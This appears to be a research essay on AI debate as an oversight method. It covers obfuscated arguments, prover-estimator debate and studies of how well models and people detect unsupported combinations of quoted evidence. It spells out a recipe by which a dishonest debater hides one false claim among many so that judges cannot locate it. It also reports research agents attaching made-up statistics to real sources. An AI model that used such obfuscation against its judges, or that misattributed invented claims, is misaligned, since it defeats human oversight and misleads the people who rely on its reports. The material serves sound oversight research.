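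The score of 0.627 is most relevant to the third assumption. The model had the correct verdict on every sub-claim, along with the evidence, and still often misjudged the whole rumour. Some of these errors may come from the data. The annotators marked about a third of the sub-claims as unverified, and a rumour can be true even if the available articles don't confirm every part of it. A stronger model might also combine the verdicts better.

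Akhter and colleagues split the rumours using FActScore's method. Applied to the Acme argument, this method would produce statements about Mira and about Alder, but it has no step for adding the claim that two documents mean the same Alder. The experiment therefore tests splitting a claim into parts without adding claims about how they fit together. Ought did ask judges about how the parts fit together, and the judges often missed what was wrong.

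Neither experiment tests the fourth assumption much. Akhter and colleagues' experiment had no opponent, and Ought's second experts had read all of a one-page review and were attacking arguments of about four steps. They could usually see what was wrong but had difficulty expressing it through quotations. With an argument of a thousand steps, an honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but not know which step to dispute.

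## The objection that a flawed step may be impossible to locate

An opponent who may dispute any step of an argument still has to find the flawed one. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that debaters defending false answers could often prevent this by using obfuscated arguments. Such an argument contains a fatal error, but neither the judge nor the honest opponent can feasibly locate the step where it occurs. The honest opponent may therefore be certain that the conclusion is false but unable to identify a specific step to dispute.

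### The physics debates of 2020

In these experiments, one person defended the right answer to a physics problem and another defended a wrong one, in front of a judge who found such problems hard. Some of the problems were about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano then found careful judges who were not experts by accepting only people who answered all five questions correctly on a test of critical reasoning and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

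They also changed the rules as dishonest debaters found ways to win. Some debaters evaded questions, so each round had to contain definite claims and objections, one of which became the subject of the next round. Others used ambiguous words and chose the convenient meaning later, so the opponent could ask what an earlier statement had meant. One of the debater's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to that statement, had to answer. In the Acme argument, a rule like this would commit the system to one Alder, but it would not show which Alder the birth record refers to.

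None of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct one for every physics problem they were studying. Their recipe was roughly this:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim would help you if you could assume it, and that an honest debater might plausibly have made it.
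4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Defend each of these two claims in the same way, and keep going.

After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or relying on several false claims that nobody has challenged. Barnes and Christiano drew some of these arguments as trees and saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every statement.

That evidence comes from a small number of problems and from the project's own participants. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the finished arguments, the answer was "not systematically". A physicist from outside the project might have been better at finding them.

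### How to hide one false claim among many

The simplest example in the 2020 post concerns RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits published as a challenge to anyone who could factor it. The question is whether it has smaller prime factors. The honest debater runs a primality test, which quickly reports that it does, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

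1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The dishonest debater chooses X so that claims 1 and 2 seem equally doubtful. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that one step of the proof must be wrong but that it is impossible to tell which. If both sides keep splitting their claims, each argument leads to a small statement that the debater making it calls correct and the opponent calls very probably correct.

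Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to work. An honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it, so a failure to find an error in the proof means more than a failure to find a factor. They thought the physics arguments did not differ so visibly from honest ones.

They also gave a version in formal logic that works for any false statement F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Logicians count an if-then statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false. If A is true, the false claim is "if A, then F", and otherwise it is "A".

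To defend these claims, the debater picks two more uncertain statements, B and C, and argues:

1. If B, then A.
2. If claim 1 is true, then A.
3. If C, then "if A, then F".
4. If claim 3 is true, then "if A, then F".

Claims 1 and 2 together imply A, and claims 3 and 4 together imply "if A, then F", so the four claims imply F. Every inference is valid, but one claim is false, and neither debater knows the facts that determine which one.

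| A | B | C | The false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | 1 |
| False | False | Either | 2 |
| True | Either | True | 3 |
| True | Either | False | 4 |

Each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims and still leaves exactly one false, so after seven rounds in total there are 128 claims, each more than 99% likely to be true.

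### One wrong step in a hundred

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes an idealised form of the problem. A debater splits a claim into many parts and gives an answer to each. Exactly one answer is wrong, and neither debater can do better than guess which one it is.

Suppose an argument depends on all 100 of its steps, and an honest opponent can say only that one of them is wrong. If the opponent picks a step at random, there is a 1% chance of picking the flawed one. In the other 99% of debates, the judge examines a correct step and the false conclusion stands.

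A dishonest opponent can give that same reply to a sound argument of 100 steps, and any step the judge examines will usually look the same in both cases. If the judge accepts the reply, every sound argument of this kind fails, which violates completeness, but if the judge rejects it, obfuscated arguments succeed, which violates soundness.

Spot checks do not help much. If one of 100 steps is flawed, checking 20 at random finds it 20% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 95. A judge who misjudges 2% of steps would also wrongly reject about two steps of a sound 100-step argument. Barnes and Christiano saw this difficulty in their honest arguments too. In two partly written trees, each with about 30 statements, the largest disagreement over a basic statement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with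 the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

The honest side has a better chance when debates are used to train an AI system, because training can involve many of them. Barnes and Christiano scored debaters on the probabilities they gave, using a logarithmic rule, instead of declaring a winner. If the dishonest side calls each of the 100 steps 99.99% certain and the honest side calls each 99% certain, the honest side loses about 0.014 points in 99 debates out of 100 and gains about 6.6 points in the remaining one, for an average gain of about 0.05 points per debate. Training needs hundreds of debates to detect this advantage, and would need millions for an argument with a million steps. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust only arguments that are small compared with the computation available for training, or that stay correct unless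 many of their steps are wrong.

### Overlooked steps and obfuscated steps

An obfuscated error is different from an error in a joining step that nobody looked at. When judges in Ought's experiment overlooked a gap between a claim and its subclaims, pointing out the gap would have been enough. Likewise, if the birth record's next line places Alder in Scotland, somebody can find the error in the Acme argument just by asking which Alder is meant and reading on.

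Anyone can inspect the steps of an obfuscated argument, and writing it out more fully only adds more steps. Finding the error requires an impractical number of checks or a calculation that nobody can carry out.

Verifying quotations solves neither problem, because an error can be in an overlooked or obfuscated step even when every quotation is genuine and every passage is true. At most, verification reduces the number of statements to check. If 60 of 100 statements are verified quotations, the error must be among the other 40. Debaters in 2020 could apparently quote Wikipedia to support basic claims, since Barnes and Christiano note that one honest argument would probably have lost because its author had not considered which quotations were available. Being able to quote sources did not prevent obfuscation in those debates.

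Obfuscation requires steps that are too hard to settle or too numerous to go through. If an opponent can judge each of 100 steps on sight, it can read them all and dispute the flawed one. A reader of the 2020 post suggested making both sides write out their full arguments at the start, in terms the judge could understand, and then quote from each other's text. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out in full. Doubly-efficient debate has the same restriction.

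Another reader proposed debating whether an argument is obfuscated. An expert may well suspect that it is, but perhaps only because experience with many physics problems makes one approach feel messy and another clean. A debater cannot easily prove that to a judge without that experience.

### Estimating doubt instead of finding the error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in June 2025 and corrected in July 2026, no longer requires the honest opponent to locate the error. One debater, Alice, is the prover and breaks the claim into parts. The other, Bob, is the estimator and only says how likely the parts are to be true. The corrected version works as follows:

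1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into a few subclaims, whose answers settle it by a rule that everyone has accepted in advance.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. This also fixes a probability for each subclaim on its own.
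4. A program draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out the answer it implies. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability, again depending on whether she named the right direction.

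Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The payments grow each round, so catching Bob late makes up for anything Alice lost earlier. Alice also receives a small initial payment if an answer drawn from Bob's first probability matches hers.

The 100-step argument shows why Bob no longer has to find the error. To keep the example short, suppose Alice splits her false conclusion into all 100 steps at once. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0%. He says exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, so he gives each step a probability of 99%. These estimates are consistent, because one wrong step is enough to make the conclusion false. Alice picks a step and says 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is correct and loses 0.99 if it is wrong. Over 100 debates, she can expect to gain 0.01 ninety-nine times and lose 0.99 once, for a total of zero. She also gets no initial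 payment, because Bob's first estimate contradicts her answer.

The theorem has two parts. In both, *d* is the number of rounds and ρ measures how strongly a conclusion depends on small errors in its parts.

- **Soundness.** For any strategy Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob, requiring comparable computation, that limits her average reward to P/ρ^(*d*+1) plus a small error. Here P is the share of questions she answers correctly.
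- **Completeness.** If Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and her arguments are stable, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any Bob, no matter how powerful he is.

Alice therefore earns the most by answering correctly, provided she knows her subject. If she has to commit to a strategy first and Bob then responds as well as he can, she will answer all but a small fraction of questions correctly.

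These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any particular one. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its method of constructing him needs the true answers to the subclaims, which nobody has, so training would have to find him another way. Bob's workload also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, because he has to cover every combination of answers. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations and 100 have about 10³⁰, so in practice Alice would have to split the 100-step argument a few parts at a time.

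### What makes an argument stable

Stability limits how much small errors about the parts can change the conclusion. Let *p*ᵢ be the true probability of part *i*, which is 1 if the part is true and 0 if it is false, and let *q*ᵢ be Bob's estimate. Let *P* and *Q* be the probabilities of the conclusion that result from the true answers and from Bob's estimates. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε:

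**|*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every part *i* implies |*Q* − *P*| ≤ ρε**

If every estimate is off by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρ percentage points.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that meets this condition with a small ρ. Suppose we accept a claim if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. If two thirds of the papers support the claim, overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of those supporting papers. If Bob gives each supporting paper a 1% chance of being wrong, he can give the claim at most a 4% chance of being false, so ρ is 4.

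An argument that needs all 100 of its steps has a ρ of 100. Bob can doubt each step by only 1% and still be certain that the conclusion is false, if he believes that exactly one step is wrong. This is the lottery paradox again, with steps in place of tickets. A majority of 50 papers out of 99 is nearly as fragile, with a ρ of 50, because one bad paper among the 50 overturns it.

How small ρ must be depends on the version. The June 2025 paper required the error in the conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in any part, though it measured errors slightly differently. Even a chain of two necessary steps fails this requirement. The corrected version allows a higher ρ, but the number of debates needed before training produces a useful signal grows in proportion to ρ^*d*.

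Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if each basic claim has enough independent evidence, an author can make a fragile argument stable by taking a majority vote over that evidence. Their protocol does not check whether the evidence is independent, so Alice could count two documents copied from the same source as two votes.

### Barnes, Irving and the question of what changed

The question mattered for plans to rely on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in May 2025, lists freedom from obfuscated arguments as one of its requirements and relies on a then-forthcoming protocol to meet it. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented that protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the AI Alignment Forum in June, and Beth Barnes was among those who replied.

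Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims into parts. A judge could always achieve soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was to achieve soundness without rejecting honest arguments that look the same, and Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

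Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety-case sketch, asked whether Barnes already knew that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Pfau thought that most people who knew of the problem had not realized this, and that the result should be significant for them. Barnes confirmed having always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem.

Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes answered that the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. Irving did not dispute this and added that the argument must also be compact and that Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims.

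Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. In the 100-step example, she would avoid the wrong step and gain 0.01 in every debate. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same knowledge and similar computing power. He said it fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model. Charlie Steiner raised the case of people whose judgements are biased in a predictable direction. Irving agreed that this could break the method and called it a big issue.

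There was little disagreement about what the theorem says. Pfau has a fair point that a training method that does not reward obfuscation is worth having even if it cannot handle every true claim. For conclusions drawn from documents, though, Barnes's objection matters more. The Acme argument needs the right Mira, the right Alder and the right date, and the stability condition penalises arguments that depend on every part in this way.

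Barnes saw two reasons for hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. The 2020 recipe might not work for every claim, and the honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The second is a protocol that could identify when the debaters would know where an error was if there were one. For example, mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a step in a proof about primality tests is right, but nobody can tell quickly whether a huge number has a factor in a given range.

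Experiments have not settled which hope is justified. Irving said that the studies since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply, and a test of whether they reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether they beat a baseline. Pfau suggested a question that resembles quotation checking, in which debaters who can see a textbook's proof of theorem X debate whether it uses theorem Y, and the judge cannot see the proof.

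### Results from later in 2026

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob then shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

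In the example with two thirds of the papers, at least a quarter of the supporting papers must be bad if Alice's conclusion is false, so checking one at random has at least a 25% chance of finding a bad one. The table compares this example with the two fragile arguments. The last column gives the number of different parts Bob must check at random for a 95% chance of finding a false one, assuming the fewest errors that would make the conclusion false.

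| What the conclusion needs | ρ | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps | 100 | 95 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 papers in support | 50 | 48 |
| A majority, with 66 of 99 papers in support | About 4 | 10 |

Unlike the earlier protocol, this one gives guarantees for each individual question. Its most important result for long arguments is a lower bound on the number of queries. If human judgement can be learned only by asking for it, no protocol can do substantially better than about ρ^*d* queries, counting both Bob's and the judge's. To be right 95% of the time about a fragile 100-step argument, Bob and the judge together need at least 90 queries. Splitting the argument into halves does not avoid this, because a 128-step argument takes seven rounds with ρ equal to 2 in each, and 2^7 is 128.

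This supports Barnes's reading, because it shows that the stability condition was not just a weakness of the 2025 protocol. Li and colleagues defend the restriction, arguing that we should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. That is good advice for a statistical claim, but it is little help to someone who must establish a person's birthplace from a chain of records.

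*How to Avoid Debate* reaches a similar limit without a second debater. A single system can prove its answer through spot checks if the answer stays the same when a small share of the judgements behind it are wrong. If the answer depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all.

Training can fail even when a good strategy exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts. In some cases, opposing debaters could never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters could learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The paper also constructs problems that debaters can learn with *m* mistakes under a perfect judge, but where *k* wrong verdicts make the number of mistakes proportional to *m* × *k*. A judge who has to tell a 99% certain step from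 a 100% certain one will probably give some wrong verdicts.

The experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* rewards clarity, which may discourage obfuscation. The prompt tells the model solving a mathematics problem that an opponent will look for any error, and that its reasoning should be easy for a less capable judge to follow. But the opponent can read the whole solution, so the experiment does not test arguments that are too large to search.

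### From three quotations to several hundred

These works study arguments in general, so applying them to quoted passages is an inference. Both recent debate protocols assume that everyone accepts the rule for combining the parts. In an argument from documents, that rule is the joining step, which is what is in doubt. An author who wants to use either protocol therefore has to first write down the hidden assumptions as parts, as in the tree for the Acme argument.

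That tree is small enough that a flawed step can be located. Besides the three quotations, it contains only five statements that do not rest on others, and an opponent can examine each one. The judge may lack the evidence to settle which Alder the record refers to, but everyone knows that this is the statement in doubt.

An argument built on three quotations can still be obfuscated if a step joining them depends on a large calculation that the quotations don't show. Suppose one passage contains a 617-digit number, another says that a certain certificate is given only to prime numbers, and a third says that every prime number submitted has received one. A system concludes that the number qualifies for the certificate, and defends the step "this number is prime" by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains an actual factor. The judge has only three short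 passages to read, but the opponent is in the same position as the honest debater in the RSA example.

When a conclusion combines hundreds of passages, a flawed step can be hard to find simply because there are so many steps to check. Suppose a system concludes that all 300 of Acme's suppliers passed an inspection. For each supplier, it quotes a line from Acme's supplier list and a line from the inspection register, and assumes that both lines refer to the same company. All 600 quotations are genuine, but one of the 300 assumptions is wrong because two companies have the same name. A judge who checks 20 pairs at random has less than a 7% chance of finding the mistake.

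This argument is long but not necessarily obfuscated. An AI opponent with access to the records can check all 300 pairs and point to the wrong one, so the judge has to rule on only that pair. If the records don't allow the opponent to identify the wrong pair, it may still be able to refute the conclusion directly. For example, a regulator might have written in a summary that one of Acme's suppliers failed, without naming it. The opponent can quote that summary without finding the wrong pair.

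The hard case is an opponent that has good reason to doubt the conclusion but no such passage to quote. It may have read thousands of pages and formed an accurate impression that no short excerpt conveys, like the physicist's sense that an approach is messy. Some errors also appear only when certain passages are read together. The 600 quotations form 179,700 pairs and almost 36 million groups of three, so an opponent may be unable to check every group for a contradiction even if it can easily read every passage.

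The system can reduce the difficulty by making a weaker claim. "At least 280 of the 300 suppliers passed" is false only if at least 21 of the matches are wrong, and in that case checking 40 matches at random would find at least one wrong match about 96% of the time. This works if the checker can recognise a wrong match, but a checker can approve one when two companies' records look as similar as those of the two Alders.

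## How often unsupported combinations of true passages are caught

The views examined so far disagree partly about how well judges can tell whether a combination of true passages supports its conclusion. If judges usually notice when it doesn't, a scheme can rely on them to check the combination. If they rarely notice, there is more reason to restrict claims to single passages, or to check each step separately if separate checks catch more errors.

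Detection rates varied widely in experiments from 2026. A mid-sized language model caught fewer than one in eight bad combinations in one test, while GPT-5.4 rejected about nine in ten in another. Many failures that look like bad combinations turn out to be missing quotations.

### Genuine quotations that leave something out

*Verifiable by Construction* measured how often genuine quotations are enough to support a claim. The researchers gave 14 models 222 questions about blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and heart disease, along with relevant sections of four American clinical guidelines. Each model had to answer in two or three sentences and attach a short quotation to every claim. A program checked the quotations' wording. Another model, given only the question, the claim and its quotations, judged whether the quotations supported every point.

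| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

One of Claude Opus 5's claims was that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week.

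For the last column, the researchers asked a model to search the guideline sections that the answering model had read for a passage stating the missing part. It found one for 316 of the 345 Claude Opus 5 claims it checked. Claude Opus 5's low score therefore came mostly from not quoting text it had read.

The instruction to give a short quotation was partly responsible. When the researchers asked instead for a quotation that supports every point, Claude Opus 5's share of fully supported claims rose to 54.0%. Some of that rise may be chance, because two more runs with the original instructions gave about 43%.

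These results show little about joining steps. The researchers sorted the shortfalls by type, and across all 14 models, 2,725 of 3,145 were details in the claim that the quotation did not contain. The category closest to a bad joining step, claims that turned an association into a cause, had only 12 cases.

In the further search, a program confirmed that each new passage was genuine, but again no separate check confirmed that the old and new passages together supported the claim. If the detail about 12 weeks came from advice for a different group of patients, the claim would still count as supported. The 85.1% figure may therefore be too high.

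### Errors when research agents combine documents

Deep-research systems combine material at several stages as they search the web and write long reports with citations. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for errors at each stage of three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the first draft.

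For each of 20 research questions, Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to ten sentences from each type of agent. A model compared each sentence with the material the agent had received. A sentence counted as a hallucination if the material did not fully support it, and as a citation fault if the material supported it but the citations were missing or incomplete.

Only unsupported sentences can wrongly combine passages, so the two kinds of error need separate figures. The last column below shows each agent's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that were hallucinations.

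| System and agent | Model | Sentences with any error | Unsupported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Agent searcher, one page at a time | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% | At most 0.9% |
| MS-Agent researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | About 43% |
| MS-Agent reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | About 48% |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | None |
| AI-Q researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | About 56% |
| AI-Q orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | About 10% |

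The agents that condensed a single page made the fewest errors. AI-Q's searcher had errors in 3.8% of its extracts from single pages but in 62.0% of its summaries of several pages. The comparison is a little unfair because the extracts were copied text.

The orchestrators also combined material, but most of their errors in AI-Q and all of their errors in MS-Agent were citation faults. Hirsch and colleagues suggest this is because the orchestrators ran on stronger models, though they did not test the same system with different models.

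Model strength does not explain the whole pattern. MS-Agent used GPT-5 nano for single-page summaries and a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, for notes and drafts. TrajectoryKit used one small model throughout, and its error rate rose from 14.9% for single-page summaries to 50.0% for researchers' notes and 92.5% for the final report. For weaker models, combining documents therefore seems harder than summarizing a single page, even if GPT-5 could combine them without adding unsupported statements.

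A sentence can be unsupported even when no passages were wrongly combined. For example, TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and attached it to a real source. Requiring a quotation for each figure would expose that error, but not a bad inference from genuine quotations. The model that judged the sentences also made mistakes, and its labels matched the human labels for 76% of a sample of 50.

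Some errors also passed through several agents unchanged. An AI-Q searcher agent wrote that the US Space Force would put tracking data into shared databases, though none of the pages it was summarising mentioned this. A researcher agent and the orchestrator then repeated the claim and cited real articles for it. Both were faithful to the text they received, so checking only their steps would have found no error.

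### Seventy families of valid and invalid combinations

Liu and Zhao isolate the step of combining passages better than either of these studies. One of the real notes they examined said that a man called Tim had been learning the violin for about four months. Tim did say in the conversations that he was learning the violin, but the four months came from a separate remark about how long he had been playing the piano again.

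To measure how often a model catches such errors, Liu and Zhao built 70 families of test cases. Each family had a valid note and an invalid one, matched for type and length. Each note appeared once with its evidence in one place and once with the evidence spread across the conversation. When the evidence for an invalid note was spread out, the passages made the parts of the note plausible but did not support the relation between them. Liu and Zhao added unrelated remarks from the same conversation to make all the cases similar in length.

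Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, caught 6 of the 70 invalid notes (8.6%) when the evidence was spread out and it judged each note as a whole. When it also received a list of everything the note asserted, it caught 8 (11.4%).

For 69 families, Liu and Zhao then replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant ones of the same length in the same positions, leaving the invalid notes unchanged.

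| How Qwen checked the note | Accepted with plausible passages | Accepted with irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|
| The whole note | 88.4% | 10.1% |
| The note with a list of its assertions | 88.4% | 0% |
| Questions about who did what | 65.2% | 0% |

Qwen therefore accepted the invalid notes because it had evidence that made their parts plausible, not simply because it accepted every note or lost track of a long conversation. This is a serious problem for quotation checking, because a system that draws a bad conclusion from verified quotations gives the judge the same kind of evidence.

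The model accepted 98.6% of valid notes when judging them as a whole, but only 11.6% after Liu and Zhao removed every passage that supported a necessary part.

### Catching bad combinations and keeping good ones

A checker's detection rate means little unless we also know what share of valid combinations it accepts. Liu and Zhao measured both on a separate set of 512 notes, including 39 valid ones that needed several passages. They compared Qwen with Gemma-4-31B, another open model of similar size.

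| What the model checked | Qwen: unsupported relations caught | Qwen: valid joint notes kept | Gemma: unsupported relations caught | Gemma: valid joint notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole note | 60.8% | 84.6% | 93.7% | 92.3% |
| Each simple statement separately | 16.5% | 74.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Questions about who did what | 39.2% | 56.4% | 97.5% | 20.5% |
| A short list of statements and the links between them | 59.5% | 94.9% | Not reported | 0% |
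| Each assertion separately, including relations | 29.1% | 89.7% | 98.7% | 76.9% |

Checking simple statements separately caught the fewest bad relations, as expected from the earlier argument about separate verdicts. Llama-3.3-70B, a third open model, also caught none this way. When it judged whole notes, it caught 59.5% and kept every valid joint note.

No method was best for both models. Writing out the links between statements worked well for Qwen, but Gemma rejected all 39 valid joint notes in the same format. Gemma did well at both tasks when it judged whole notes, so a model of this size can sometimes tell good and bad combinations apart. However, Gemma's 93.7% and Qwen's 8.6% come from different tests, and not all of the 512 notes were built to have their evidence spread out.

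On another set of 235 notes, Qwen caught only 29% to 56% of the unsupported ones, even though Liu and Zhao gave it the correct passages and a correct breakdown of each note. The rate depended on how they presented the breakdown.

The models also often missed errors in notes that AI agents had written in ordinary use. Of the 391 such notes for which Liu and Zhao had clear labels, 78 were unsupported or contradicted. Depending on the method, the models accepted 59% to 90% of these bad notes and 84% to 97% of the valid ones.

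Of all the notes, 20% were bad. Screening with Qwen would reduce the share of bad notes among those accepted to about 17%, and screening with Gemma would reduce it to about 14%, when each model was given a wider set of passages and a list of each note's assertions. These figures do not measure unsupported combinations alone, because the notes also contained other kinds of error, such as presenting a plan as something that had already happened. Most of the labels came from other models, and people who reviewed a sample of the labels agreed with 96% of them.

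More evidence helped the models accept valid notes but did not reliably help them reject bad ones. When Gemma was also given passages the writer had not cited, it accepted 97.1% of valid notes, up from 83.7%, and 76.9% of bad notes, up from 66.7%. Adding the list of assertions then reduced its acceptance of bad notes to 59.0%.

### When extra checks reject true conclusions

Checking more statements can also make a model reject a note it would otherwise accept. Liu and Zhao took valid notes and, without changing the notes or the evidence, asked the models to check two or four extra true statements about the same conversation.

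| Model | Valid notes accepted with no extra checks | With two extra checks | With four extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99.4% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Gemma | 93.3% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama | 97.4% | Not tested | 35.5% |

Qwen's answers barely changed, but its confidence fell for almost every note. With four extra checks, its odds of accepting a typical note fell by a factor of about 2,000. Its initial confidence was so high that most notes still stayed above the acceptance threshold. A stricter threshold would have turned more of these drops into rejections.

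Small errors adding up cannot explain Gemma's result. If the extra checks failed independently, each would have to fail about 60% of the time to reduce acceptance from 93.3% to 2.6%. The test itself may have contributed, because the extra statements came from other notes and Liu and Zhao did not change the evidence to match. The evidence may therefore have lacked passages supporting those statements. In that case, Gemma's answer that the evidence did not cover everything on the list was partly correct.

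The test therefore shows that asking for one verdict on a growing list can be risky, though not that every extra check has serious drawbacks. Developers need to measure how many valid conclusions they lose. In Liu and Zhao's later tests, removing a valid note raised an AI agent's failure rate on questions that depended on it by 92.8 to 99.5 percentage points.

### Results for stronger models

In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on a similar problem. They started with scientific claims that people had checked against clinical trial reports, tables or charts. For each true claim, they had GPT-5 mini list simple observations from the evidence, combine these into relations, and combine those into conclusions. GPT-5 mini then changed one relation or conclusion to make the claim false while leaving the simple observations true. People removed ambiguous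 results, which left about 200 bad combinations for each type of evidence.

The results for clinical trial reports are the most relevant here because the evidence is text. An ordinary false claim in this table has an obvious error, such as a changed number.

| Model | Valid claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Bad combinations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
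| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |

These rates are much higher than Qwen's 8.6%, but better models probably explain only part of the difference. Here the evidence contradicted the bad combinations, so a thorough reader could find the error. Liu and Zhao's spread-out cases contained an unsupported relation but no contradiction. The three Acme quotations are more like those cases, because a reader can't tell from them that there are two Alders.

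All three models still missed bad combinations more often than ordinary false claims. With charts, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 87.3% of ordinary false claims but only 60.6% of bad combinations. Liu, Rao and colleagues think the models tend to check the most prominent part of a claim and accept the rest.

The researchers also gave the models different kinds of help. Listing the relevant observations did not consistently improve their results, which suggests that the models already had the facts. Explaining how the observations combined helped more, and adding the correct conclusions brought the models close to perfect accuracy on reports and tables. But a system defending a false conclusion would supply a false explanation, so this result does not show that its explanation would help a judge.

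With stricter instructions, Gemini 3 Flash caught more bad combinations but also rejected more valid claims. The researchers told it either to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part, or to list the claim's parts first.

### Tests with human readers

The closest test with human readers is *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), though it did not use unsupported combinations of true passages. It asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw three retrieved paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation written by a model.

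| What readers saw | Correct judgements | Answers accepted | Average time for a correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 45.8 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 64.7% | 33.0 seconds |
| A model's explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 25.4 seconds |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. But although only 70% of the answers were right, readers who saw an explanation accepted far more than that, and they missed more of the wrong ones. Passages alone did not have this effect, so how carefully readers check an answer may depend on whether they have already seen a model's explanation of it.

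All three groups found it harder to judge lists and summaries than simple facts such as a location. For these longer answers, readers with the full article did better than those with an explanation and somewhat better than those with three paragraphs, though the second difference could be due to chance. This fits the idea that judging a combination is harder than checking a fact. However, the wrong answers were plainly wrong, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Canada, so Irons and colleagues did not test whether people notice an unsupported link between true statements.

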